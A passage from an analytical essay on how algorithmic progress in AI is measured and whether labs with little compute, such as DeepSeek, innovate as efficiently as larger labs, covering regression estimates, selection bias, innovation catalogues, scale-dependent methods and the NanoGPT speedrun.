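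The same correction would make DeepSeek-V3's own compute factor about 16 times higher. The company's factor would rise by less, because its developer effect averages over several models, but the published 2.3 is very probably too low. Other mixture-of-experts models in the data may have the same problem. DeepSeek is the best-known lab with little compute, and its efficiency score, the lowest in the study, seems to come partly from a counting error.

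### Developers that build larger models

One test in the paper comes close to comparing labs with more and less compute. For each developer, Mertens and colleagues calculated how large its models were, on average, compared with other models from the same period, then checked whether developers of larger models had higher or lower compute factors. Developers whose models used ten times as much compute had compute factors 6.6 points lower on average, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

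The slope is weak evidence that labs with less compute use it more carefully. The test has about ten data points, and because it uses the compute factor rather than its logarithm, the two values near 60 affect the result far more than the rest. Those values belong to Microsoft and Nvidia, which are placed at the low end of the scale because they released small models. Both companies have enormous numbers of chips and would be at the opposite end if ranked by research compute. Microsoft's best-known series, Phi, also learns largely from synthetic text that other models write.

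Errors in the compute figures also push the slope downwards. If the compute estimate for a developer's models is ten times too high, the models seem ten times larger than they are. They also seem to do worse than their compute predicts, so the developer looks less efficient and its compute factor falls tenfold. Random errors of this kind would produce a negative slope even if size and efficiency were unrelated, and the figures for both GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 appear to have errors in this direction.

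Mertens and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that developers can test and tune small models more often. This is plausible, and it weakens the case that labs with little compute do better research. Small experiments take little compute, so any lab can repeat them, but a lab with a large research budget can run more. The data can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that labs with less compute use it more carefully, so the test doesn't show whether labs with more compute make faster or slower algorithmic progress.

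### What a developer effect leaves out

Even a precise estimate of a developer effect would show only a lab's average efficiency over two and a half years, not how fast that efficiency grew. A lab whose compute factor stayed at 10 throughout would get the same effect as one whose factor rose steadily from 2 to 50. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the benefit of compute changed over time, but they had too few models from each company to do the same for developer effects. Their analysis therefore treats any improvement by a single lab as unexplained differences between its models.

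The equation also uses the compute of one training run, whereas the question here concerns research compute. In 2025, the training run for OpenAI's main model shrank while the company's research compute grew, so a regression on training compute would place OpenAI lower on the scale that year. If that research succeeded, the data would show a model with excellent methods and little training compute, but would not include the research compute behind those methods.

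Distillation causes a similar error, because a small model learns from a stronger model's outputs but the calculation leaves out the stronger model's compute. Mertens and colleagues find that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among the named developers, and about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling the larger model into it, so the low figure covers only the last step. Ho and colleagues drop distilled models from their 2025 analysis for this reason, although developers often don't reveal which models are distilled.

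Scores on a single test also depend on whether a developer chose to do well on it. When Ho and colleagues predicted scores from a general measure of capability, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A lab with the same research budget could therefore have a high or low developer effect, depending on which test the analyst picks. Developers can also train specifically for popular tests, which may be especially common with smaller distilled models.

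The equation also assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same amount at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues argue that most past progress instead helped large models more. They give an extreme example in which better methods raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, so a lab with little compute gains nothing from further improvements once it reaches that limit. A small lab might then know the same methods as a large one and still look less efficient, because its training runs are too small to benefit from them.

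Mertens and colleagues tested whether newer methods suit larger models by letting the benefit of compute differ between periods. Their estimate rises from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and then 0.80, as one would expect if they did. However, the increases are smaller than their standard errors, so the test neither confirms scale-dependence nor rules it out. Splitting the named developers' models by size gives a bigger difference in the opposite direction, with an estimated gain from tenfold compute of 1.10 in log-odds among smaller models and 0.47 among larger ones. The choice of estimate matters because it determines how much compute a gap in scores is equivalent to. A gap of 0.3 in log-odds is equivalent to a compute factor of 1.9 using the estimate for smaller models and 4.4 using the estimate for larger ones.

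### Selection bias

A deeper problem is that labs choose how much compute to use. They usually test a method on small experiments first and then decide how large a training run to pay for, so compute may depend on how good the method is. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what this does to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which treated all labs as equally good at any given date. Whitfill's version of their equation, simplified to the effect of training data, is

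log of error = constant − β · log(data) − β_year · years − β · ε

Error is the model's prediction error, so lower is better. β measures how much more data helps, and β_year how much each passing year helps. The last term, ε, is how far a particular lab's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that year. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress is β_year / β. Analysts leave out ε because they can't observe it, which does no harm if ε is unrelated to how much data labs use. But if labs with better methods also use more data, analysts attribute some of the benefit of those methods to data, so their estimate of β is too high and their estimate of the rate of progress is too low. If labs with better methods use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

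A made-up example with two labs shows how large the error can be. Capability is measured in points, and a tenfold increase in compute is worth one point. In the second year, both labs use ten times as much compute as in the first and improve their methods about 3.2-fold, which is worth half a point. Lab B uses ten times as much compute as Lab A in both years. In the first case, Lab A's methods are 3.2 times better than Lab B's, and in the second, Lab B's are better by the same margin.

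| | Compute, year 1 | Compute, year 2 | Points if A has better methods | Points if B has better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 24.5, then 26.0 | 24.0, then 25.5 |
| Lab B | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 25.0, then 26.5 | 25.5, then 27.0 |

An analyst who assumes that both labs have equally good methods will overestimate algorithmic progress if Lab A's methods are better. In the first year, Lab B used ten times as much compute as Lab A and scored only half a point more, so tenfold compute seems to be worth half a point. Each lab gained 1.5 points between the two years, so the analyst credits half a point to compute and one point to better methods. At half a point per tenfold increase in compute, one point equals a 100-fold gain in efficiency in one year, but the true gain was 3.2-fold.

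If Lab B has the better methods, it scores 1.5 points more than Lab A in the first year, so tenfold compute seems to be worth 1.5 points. That estimate accounts for the whole gain between the two years, so the analyst concludes that nobody's methods improved. The two cases differ only in which lab had the better methods, not in the labs' compute or how fast they improved.

Whitfill gives reasons to expect either case. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, so compute and quality would go together. But a company with good methods may not need much compute. In his hypothetical example, Anthropic is competing with xAI and has no reason to use more data if its methods are good enough to win with a modest amount. Standard estimates of progress depend on already knowing whether labs with more compute have better methods, which is very nearly the question that comparisons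 between labs are supposed to answer.

To see how large the bias might be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper and a known rate of progress of 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. His summary of the work, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, reports that the largest error across the simulations was about fourfold in either direction. He warns against taking the sizes of the errors seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed labs differ.

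Whitfill also makes a speculative comparison with experiments in which researchers train models of different sizes with the same methods, so there is no selection. These experiments give a β of around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got around 0.04 from data on published models. If selection caused the whole difference, the rate of progress would be overstated about nine times. A threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13% a year, because the correction divides the logarithm of the gain. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues had already explained the gap by the scale of the models in their data. Anson Ho nevertheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

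The regression by Mertens and colleagues deals with part of this. Because each named developer has its own effect, a lab that was always better than the rest no longer distorts the estimated benefit of compute. But a lab that found a better recipe in 2024 and then changed the size of its next training run would still distort it, since the developer effect can't change over time. Most of the other developers share a single effect. Any bias in the estimated benefit of compute affects every compute factor, because the formula divides by that estimate. If the true value were 0.60, one standard error below the estimate of 0.789, Microsoft's factor would be about 230 instead of 60. If it were one standard error above, the factor would be 27.

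In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimate k, the benefit of compute, only within families of models that share a recipe, so differences in methods can't distort the estimate. But they apply the figure from Meta's Llama models to every other lab. If compute helps another lab's models more or less than it helps Llama, the method misstates that lab's efficiency.

Whitfill suggests experiments that randomly assign compute or methods, or finding something that changes a lab's compute without affecting the quality of its methods. US export controls come fairly close to the second, because they limited Chinese labs' access to chips for reasons unrelated to how well those labs train models. However, the controls affected nearly all Chinese labs at once, so their effect is hard to separate from other differences between Chinese and American companies. They may also have changed which methods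 Chinese labs worked on.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

In December 2025, MIRI published an estimate of 60-fold yearly catch-up progress that does not rely on fitting one equation to all models. Catch-up progress can differ a lot from how fast the best methods at leading labs improve.

MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten tests. For each of 13 score levels, it selected the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell about 9-fold per year at a score of 20, 17-fold at 30, and 30,000-fold at 45. The median was 16-fold, and an average with subjective weights was 57-fold. MIRI's best guess after considering other evidence was 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

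The weighted average depends heavily on one level, the score of 45, without which it drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The line for that level begins with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later, with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, the method turns a difference in efficiency between two labs into a rate of progress because the less efficient lab happened to release first.

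Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that compute-heavy models such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. He said xAI and Meta were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency. MIRI reran the analysis without the two models and got a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold. Shah then accepted that his claim was wrong, but he still thought it a bad sign that removing one or two models could change the average that much and that the estimates for different levels varied so widely.

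He had other reasons to think the figure too high. Developers of later models are more likely to have trained for the tests in the index. Later models also reason at length before answering, and the estimates leave out the extra compute this uses each time somebody runs them. In MIRI's own comparison of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is a pace of nearly 50-fold a year, but the newer model generated about seven times as much text to complete the same tests.

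Despite their disagreement, MIRI and Shah made similar forecasts of the least training compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train that model. MIRI forecast 1.9 × 10²³, a 20-fold fall, and Shah forecast about 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall. Shah expected his figure to overstate true catch-up progress, because models can do well on an index without matching the older model's general ability.

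MIRI also disagrees with Ho and colleagues about which models to count. Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method as MIRI in an appendix to their 2025 paper, found a median of about 10-fold with a range from 2 to 400, and considered it less reliable than their main approach. MIRI replied that the main approach rests on only 12 Llama models. It also objected to leaving out distilled models, since developers will keep using strong models to train new ones. An estimate of how soon a small company could build a model as capable as today's best should include distilled models, but they are misleading for judging how fast a lab's own research is, because much of what they learned came from another lab's work.

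At the opposite extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in 2026, estimates that improvements to the core training method have raised efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That excludes the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and a 2022 correction to training recipes. The paper attributes much of the remaining gain to better data and distillation. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could keep accelerating itself without more compute.

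The most useful part of the dispute for comparing labs is Shah's proposal to report two rates, one for catching up with models such as Grok and Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. The first would mostly measure how inefficient xAI and Meta were, while the second would be closer to the speed of progress beyond the best methods. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish their training compute, so their models are often missing from the data. For example, OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly with less compute, but MIRI left o1 out because it had no good estimate of the model's compute.

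## Where innovations came from and how much compute they needed

A regression on finished models can estimate which developers use compute most efficiently, but it can't show who found the methods they used. Another approach is to find the paper that introduced each method and work out how much compute its experiments took. If useful methods mostly come from large experiments, a lab with a tenth of the compute should find fewer of them.

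### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined two models whose developers described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both build on earlier models, so Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, also went through the reports on LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

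For each innovation he estimated two quantities from the original paper. The first is the total number of operations used to train every model in the paper, including ablation runs, which remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. The second is the combined peak speed of the chips, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An H100 counts as about 1,000 TFLOP/s. An innovation can be high on one measure and low on the other. ZeRO, a Microsoft technique for spreading a model's memory over many chips, needed 50,000 TFLOP/s of hardware but hardly any operations, because a few training steps were enough to show that it worked. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations.

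The Transformer needed very little compute. Barnett estimates that its inventors used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the models in their 2017 paper, on one machine with eight P100 chips. Together those chips had less than a tenth of the peak speed of a single H100.

Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold (1.4 to 2.8). The computing speed that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. Barnett estimates that capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half of the innovations, and that capping hardware at eight H100s would also have ruled out about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls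 are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

The "half" is an average over a decade of research, and the share is lower for recent innovations. Of the 22 innovations published before 2023, 17 fall under a cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about GPT-2's training compute. Only 4 of the 14 published since then do, and two of those 4 used a negligible number of operations. If the trend toward higher compute continues to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

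The result for eight H100s is even weaker, because Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Nine of the eleven innovations that used more than 5 × 10²² FLOP have no hardware figure, so the calculation leaves out most of the largest experiments.

But even the largest experiments were cheap by an AI lab's standards. At the price used earlier for final training runs, about $22 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, the experiments in the most expensive paper in the catalogue would cost about $850,000 to repeat. The reported experiments for all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than half the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. At the same price, they would cost about $3.3 million. MiniMax, which had the smallest budget in the spending records, spent about 40 times as much on R&D compute in a year.

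### Failed attempts and follow-up tests

Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers. He calls the totals a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, though they could perhaps have used less if they had needed to. Nobody has published the ratio of failed or unreported experiments to reported ones, and the conclusion for labs with little compute depends on it. If the true total were ten times the reported one, the 36 innovations would have cost about $33 million, which MiniMax could afford. If it were a hundred times, they would have cost $330 million, more than twice MiniMax's yearly R&D compute budget but only about 7% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

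OpenAI's research compute that year cost over a thousand times as much as all the experiments in the catalogue combined. Much of that compute went to work that Barnett doesn't try to count, but the difference is still a reason not to treat published experiments as a measure of what research costs.

The catalogue also mostly leaves out experiments that test whether somebody else's idea works in a new setting, but it does include one example. In 2022, OpenAI published a way of training models to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage, which is useful for writing code. It reported using 6.6 × 10²² FLOP for its experiments. Two years later, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to test the method for its own coding model. A lab that adopts a published idea doesn't need the compute to discover it, but may still need a lot of compute to test it.

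Barnett also left out post-training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. Post-training experiments often use smaller models but many more runs. The 36 innovations therefore provide little evidence about how much compute it took to develop the methods that have improved AI systems most since 2024.

### Who introduced the main innovations

Companies introduced 29 of the 36 innovations and academic groups introduced seven. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all have far more compute than most developers, account for 19 of the 29. The United States was the sole or joint origin of 24 innovations, and China of six. DeepSeek introduced five of those six, and Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite work from their own organisation, so the count probably overstates China's share.

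The table gives some of the best-known innovations and adds three that the catalogue doesn't cover. The compute figures are Barnett's.

| Innovation | What it does | Introduced by | Compute for reported experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Updates a model's weights during training | University of Freiburg, 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | Lets a model relate every word to every earlier one | Google, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
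| Rotary position embedding | Tells the model the order of the words | Zhuiyi Technology, China, 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | Performs the Transformer's main calculation faster | Stanford-led team, 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Set how to split compute between model size and data | DeepMind, 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention | Reduces the memory a model needs when it runs | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
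| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | Meta, 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| GRPO | Simplifies reinforcement learning by comparing several answers to one problem | DeepSeek, 2024 | – |
| Muon | Updates a model's weights, as AdamW does, in fewer steps | Keller Jordan and collaborators, 2024 | – |
| Reasoning models (o1) | Work through a problem at length before answering | OpenAI, 2024 | – |

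The labs with the most compute did best on research that required large experiments. Scaling laws are the clearest case, because researchers have to train many models of different sizes to find them. Better optimisers, such as AdamW and Muon, and ways of encoding word order came from a university, an informal group and a small Chinese company. Researchers can test such ideas on small models. DeepSeek is an intermediate case. It has a tenth or less of the leading labs' compute, but its main architectural changes relied on experiments of around 10²³ FLOP.

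Whether a lab is a company or a university is a poor proxy for how much compute it has. Six of the seven academic papers used less than 10²¹ FLOP, but one of those six ran on hardware capable of 400,000 TFLOP/s, or about 400 H100s. The researchers probably had help from a company or a national computing centre. Zhuiyi counts as industry but needed the equivalent of one H100.

### What secrecy does to the count

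Barnett's method can only find ideas that somebody published and that Meta or DeepSeek then used. OpenAI's most recent entry is the 2022 paper on filling in missing text, and Anthropic has none, but this doesn't show that OpenAI stopped finding better methods in 2022 or that Anthropic never found any. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an essay in which Amodei says that every frontier company regularly discovers methods with a compute factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. Amodei has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check, but nothing published contradicts him.

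Counting papers has the same problem and also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Secrecy changed over time, too. If the labs with the most compute published less after 2022 while DeepSeek kept publishing, any count would show innovation shifting towards labs with less compute, even if each lab's rate of discovery stayed the same.

Secrecy can also lead people to credit the wrong lab. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it was trained. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and explained its training method. Someone who traced reasoning methods through later developers' citations would therefore identify DeepSeek as the source.

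These factors bias innovation counts against labs with a lot of compute. The large share of older innovations from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia is fairly informative because those companies published much of their work at the time. DeepSeek's share since 2023 is much harder to interpret.

### Testing methods on a small GPT-2

The compute needed to invent a method can differ from the compute needed to benefit from it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), an Epoch AI guest post, describes how a team at the University of Chicago's XLab tried to measure the compute needed to benefit. The team calls a method compute-independent if it helps small models and keeps helping as they grow, and compute-dependent if it gives little benefit, or even does harm, until models are large.

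The team reviewed successive generations of GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek models to find the methods developers had kept. It then added the ones it had the resources to test to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a tenth the size of the full model. It calculated each method's compute factor from the model's prediction error on web text.

Three compute-independent methods together gave a compute factor of about 3.5: rotary position embeddings, FlashAttention, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. FlashAttention gets the same answer as the ordinary calculation in less time, so its part of the gain is a saving in chip time rather than operations. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no benefit in training. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on models too small to run short of memory, and it became valuable only when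 models grew.

Josephson concludes that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, each contributing a factor of 10 to 50 or more. The experiments can't support that figure, because the team trained models of only one size. The classification came partly from reading papers, and Josephson says nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and methods derived from it. His argument that such methods need a lot of compute to discover also fits the Transformer badly, since by Barnett's estimate Google developed it on eight chips.

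Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, raised a related objection. He argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few training runs reach the frontier scale. Josephson replied that an experiment on a few hundred H100s now counts as small next to a frontier training run, but is far beyond what an independent researcher can afford. He thinks labs with a lot of compute can learn enough from experiments of this size to find the methods that work well at scale.

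### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

To show that a method depends on scale, researchers have to train models of several sizes with and without it. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues did so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (first released in November 2025 and since revised). They treat the compute factor as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given performance, the new one needs only C / f(C). A method is scale-dependent if f(C) grows with C.

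They began with ablations on a small Transformer, replacing its activation function, position encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedule or optimiser with an older alternative. Each change made a difference of less than a factor of 2. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7 between the two, but they measured 7.9. The gains overlap, so multiplying the figures from separate papers overstates total progress.

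Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted the results to

error − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here 1.9 is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and α measures how quickly the rest of the error falls with compute. The fitted α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's remaining error and 14% of the LSTM's, so the LSTM needs a growing multiple of the Transformer's compute to match it. That multiple, the Transformer's compute factor, was 7.9 at the performance the Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 at the performance it reaches with about 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the fitted lines to 2017 levels of compute gives a factor of about 77. By contrast, a Transformer with four older components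 had an α of 0.089, close to the modern one's, so those four changes together give about the same compute factor at every size.

These results are hard to fit into Josephson's two categories. The Transformer already beat the LSTM almost eightfold in tiny models, and its lead grew with scale. By his team's definitions it should count as compute-independent, yet it is their main example of a compute-dependent method. It is more useful to ask how fast a method's gain grows with scale and whether the gain is visible at a size that a lab has enough compute to test.

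The second scale-dependent change corrected an error in the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Those laws recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and only a little on more training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found in 2022 that the two should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which the correction is worth about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. A lab training small models therefore had almost nothing to gain from the correction and almost no chance of noticing the error. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took two years partly for this reason and partly because it was expensive to train enough large models to find the error. The historical benefit is uncertain because outsiders don't know which rule many labs were following.

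To reconstruct progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their fits to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model that year. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold, or about 3,360-fold in total. The first two changes, which are scale-dependent, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, their summary of an earlier version, extrapolates to 2025 and attributes less than 10% of the gain to the other methods.

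Ho and colleagues had estimated from their data on published models that the Transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of all algorithmic gains on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues put the share at 72%. Much of what Ho and colleagues recorded as a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have been one idea from 2017 becoming more valuable as labs trained larger models.

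### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The conclusion applies at a scale about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, so a small error in the slope of either line would cause a large error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold when they kept the lines fixed at the performance measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they kept A fixed, which also changes the fit within the measured range. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in each case, but the size of the total gain is close to unknown.

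The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs since. Gundlach and colleagues point out that SGD, a simple optimiser, seemed much worse than newer ones for training Transformers until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. Better settings might narrow the gap for LSTMs too. The experiments also hold training data constant, so they don't measure improvements in data.

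Other evidence suggests that scale-dependence is more common than the experiments found. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, the design DeepSeek-V3 uses, give a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

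Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Nobody has measured compute factors for this method at different scales, but Forethought thinks the gain probably grows with scale. A model learns from its successes, so a weak model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and several studies report that small models stop improving much earlier than larger ones. The gain from some other methods shrinks with scale. One paper claims that filtering training data helps at low compute but hurts once compute is large enough. If so, a lab with little compute would benefit from filtering that a lab with more compute should skip.

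### Progress on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows what researchers can find on very little compute. Contributors compete to train a small language model (about 124 million parameters) to a fixed prediction error in the shortest time on eight H100s. They can change almost everything except the data and the target. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, reviewed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

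Most of the speedup came from existing ideas. With Claude's help, METR classified each record by the origin of its main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work gave 3-fold, and new inventions gave 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, Muon, but about a third of the later ones did, once the contributors had used up the published ideas. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 from Moonshot and GLM-4.5 from Zhipu. An informal group working with eight chips can therefore change how labs train frontier-scale models, though Muon is so far the exception.

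In July, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the records took. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% speedup for around 140 hours of work. It also asked an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' reports. The total was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. For the later records, each 1% speedup took about 16 hours, or $2,500.

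These numbers are rough. The AI model's estimates matched the contributors' only weakly, and the total leaves out work that is hard to assign to one record, such as the roughly 500 hours one of the two contributors spent in a year thinking and talking about ideas in general. METR also found that an original improvement took roughly eight times as much work per 1% as one copied from elsewhere, which suggests that labs can save a lot of work by using other people's results.

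The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Each had paid only $3,000 to $4,000 for chips across all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. This is strong evidence about the speedrun but weak evidence about frontier labs, because speedrun experiments are extremely cheap. Eight chips running for 86 seconds cost about 40 cents at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, researchers will run out of ideas before they run out of money, but if a test at realistic scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, even a rich lab has to choose which ideas to try. AI agents are also beginning to do this kind of work, and in *TasteVal* (2026) Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed human researchers on four tasks at lower cost.

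The amount of work needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the model of innovation introduced earlier, that corresponds to a β near zero, meaning ideas weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. Like Barnett's catalogue, the speedrun's records leave out ideas that nobody managed to make work.

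The improvement since GPT-2 is much slower when measured in operations instead of minutes. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, written by a member of the team behind the LSTM experiments, estimates a gain of 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is higher, at 2.5-fold a year, but METR's account of the calculation shows that it also counts software that performs the same operations faster. The 1.6-fold rate matches the one Gundlach and colleagues infer for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. It is well below most estimates for frontier models, which suggests that algorithmic progress is slower for developers who keep working at small scale.

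However, the speedrun doesn't directly show which gains would hold at larger scale. Improvements were slightly larger in the 124-million-parameter competition than in one for a model nearly three times the size. Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, and some are settings tuned to this one task. The competition also keeps data fixed, so better data could add to the rate of progress.

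### What a lab with more compute gets from the same idea

Scale-dependent methods make extra compute more useful, so they widen the capability gap between labs that use the same methods. Suppose one lab has ten times as much training compute as another. Its model would have about 14% less remaining error than the other lab's if both trained LSTMs, and about 19% less if both trained Transformers. Both labs improve by switching to Transformers, but the lab with more compute improves more, even if the other lab invented the Transformer.

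A large lab's lead in algorithmic efficiency is easy to exaggerate by choosing an old method as the reference. Suppose two labs both use the Transformer and one has ten times as much compute. Measured against LSTMs, the Transformer's compute factor grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, so the larger lab seems to have 24 times as much effective compute. Measured against the Transformer, it has 10 times as much. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs and nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers. Some of the apparent efficiency lead of large labs may therefore come from counting the benefit of their compute twice.

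Forethought estimates the size of this effect from 2017 to 2025, using figures from the earlier version of the LSTM paper. It compares a developer whose training compute grew with the frontier to one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first gained 21,400-fold in efficiency over LSTMs, doubling about every 7 months, and the second gained 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. These figures are as uncertain as the extrapolation behind them, and a developer stuck at 10¹⁸ FLOP is much further behind than any lab in the spending records.

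The other advantage is in testing. A method that helps only above a certain size looks worthless, or harmful, to a lab that can't train a model that large. Chinchilla, whose benefit was barely measurable at 10²⁰ FLOP, is the best documented example. But the Transformer's steeper slope was visible in models that Gundlach and colleagues trained in three days on eight V100s, chips several generations older than the H100. Labs can find some scale-dependent methods with little compute by comparing slopes at several small sizes. Although Chinchilla's experiments were expensive in 2022, 10²³ FLOP would cost about $220,000 today, well within the budget of MiniMax or Zhipu.

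A lab also only needs to know whether a method works at the scale of its own training runs. If a lab with a tenth of the compute trains models a tenth of the size, it can test methods at the same fraction of its final run as the larger lab can. It misses methods that help only above its own scale, but it couldn't have used those yet. This becomes a disadvantage later, when it trains larger models and has to find or copy the methods that the larger lab already uses.

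Forethought argues that methods that depend on scale get easier to find as compute grows. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's compute, so researchers would need less skill to notice the advantage than they did in 2017. On this view, the lab with more compute finds each new method first because it reaches the necessary scale first. At recent growth rates, a lab with a tenth of the compute would take about 20 months to reach the larger lab's current scale. That is a rough upper limit on its delay in finding such methods, and published papers or leaks would shorten the delay.

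## DeepSeek and other labs with little compute

Histories of single methods don't show whether a lab with little compute can combine them into a model that competes with the leaders. People most often cite DeepSeek as a lab that has done this. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Its reasoning model R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several hard tests, and many news reports put R1's cost at under $6 million.

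### Chips and spending

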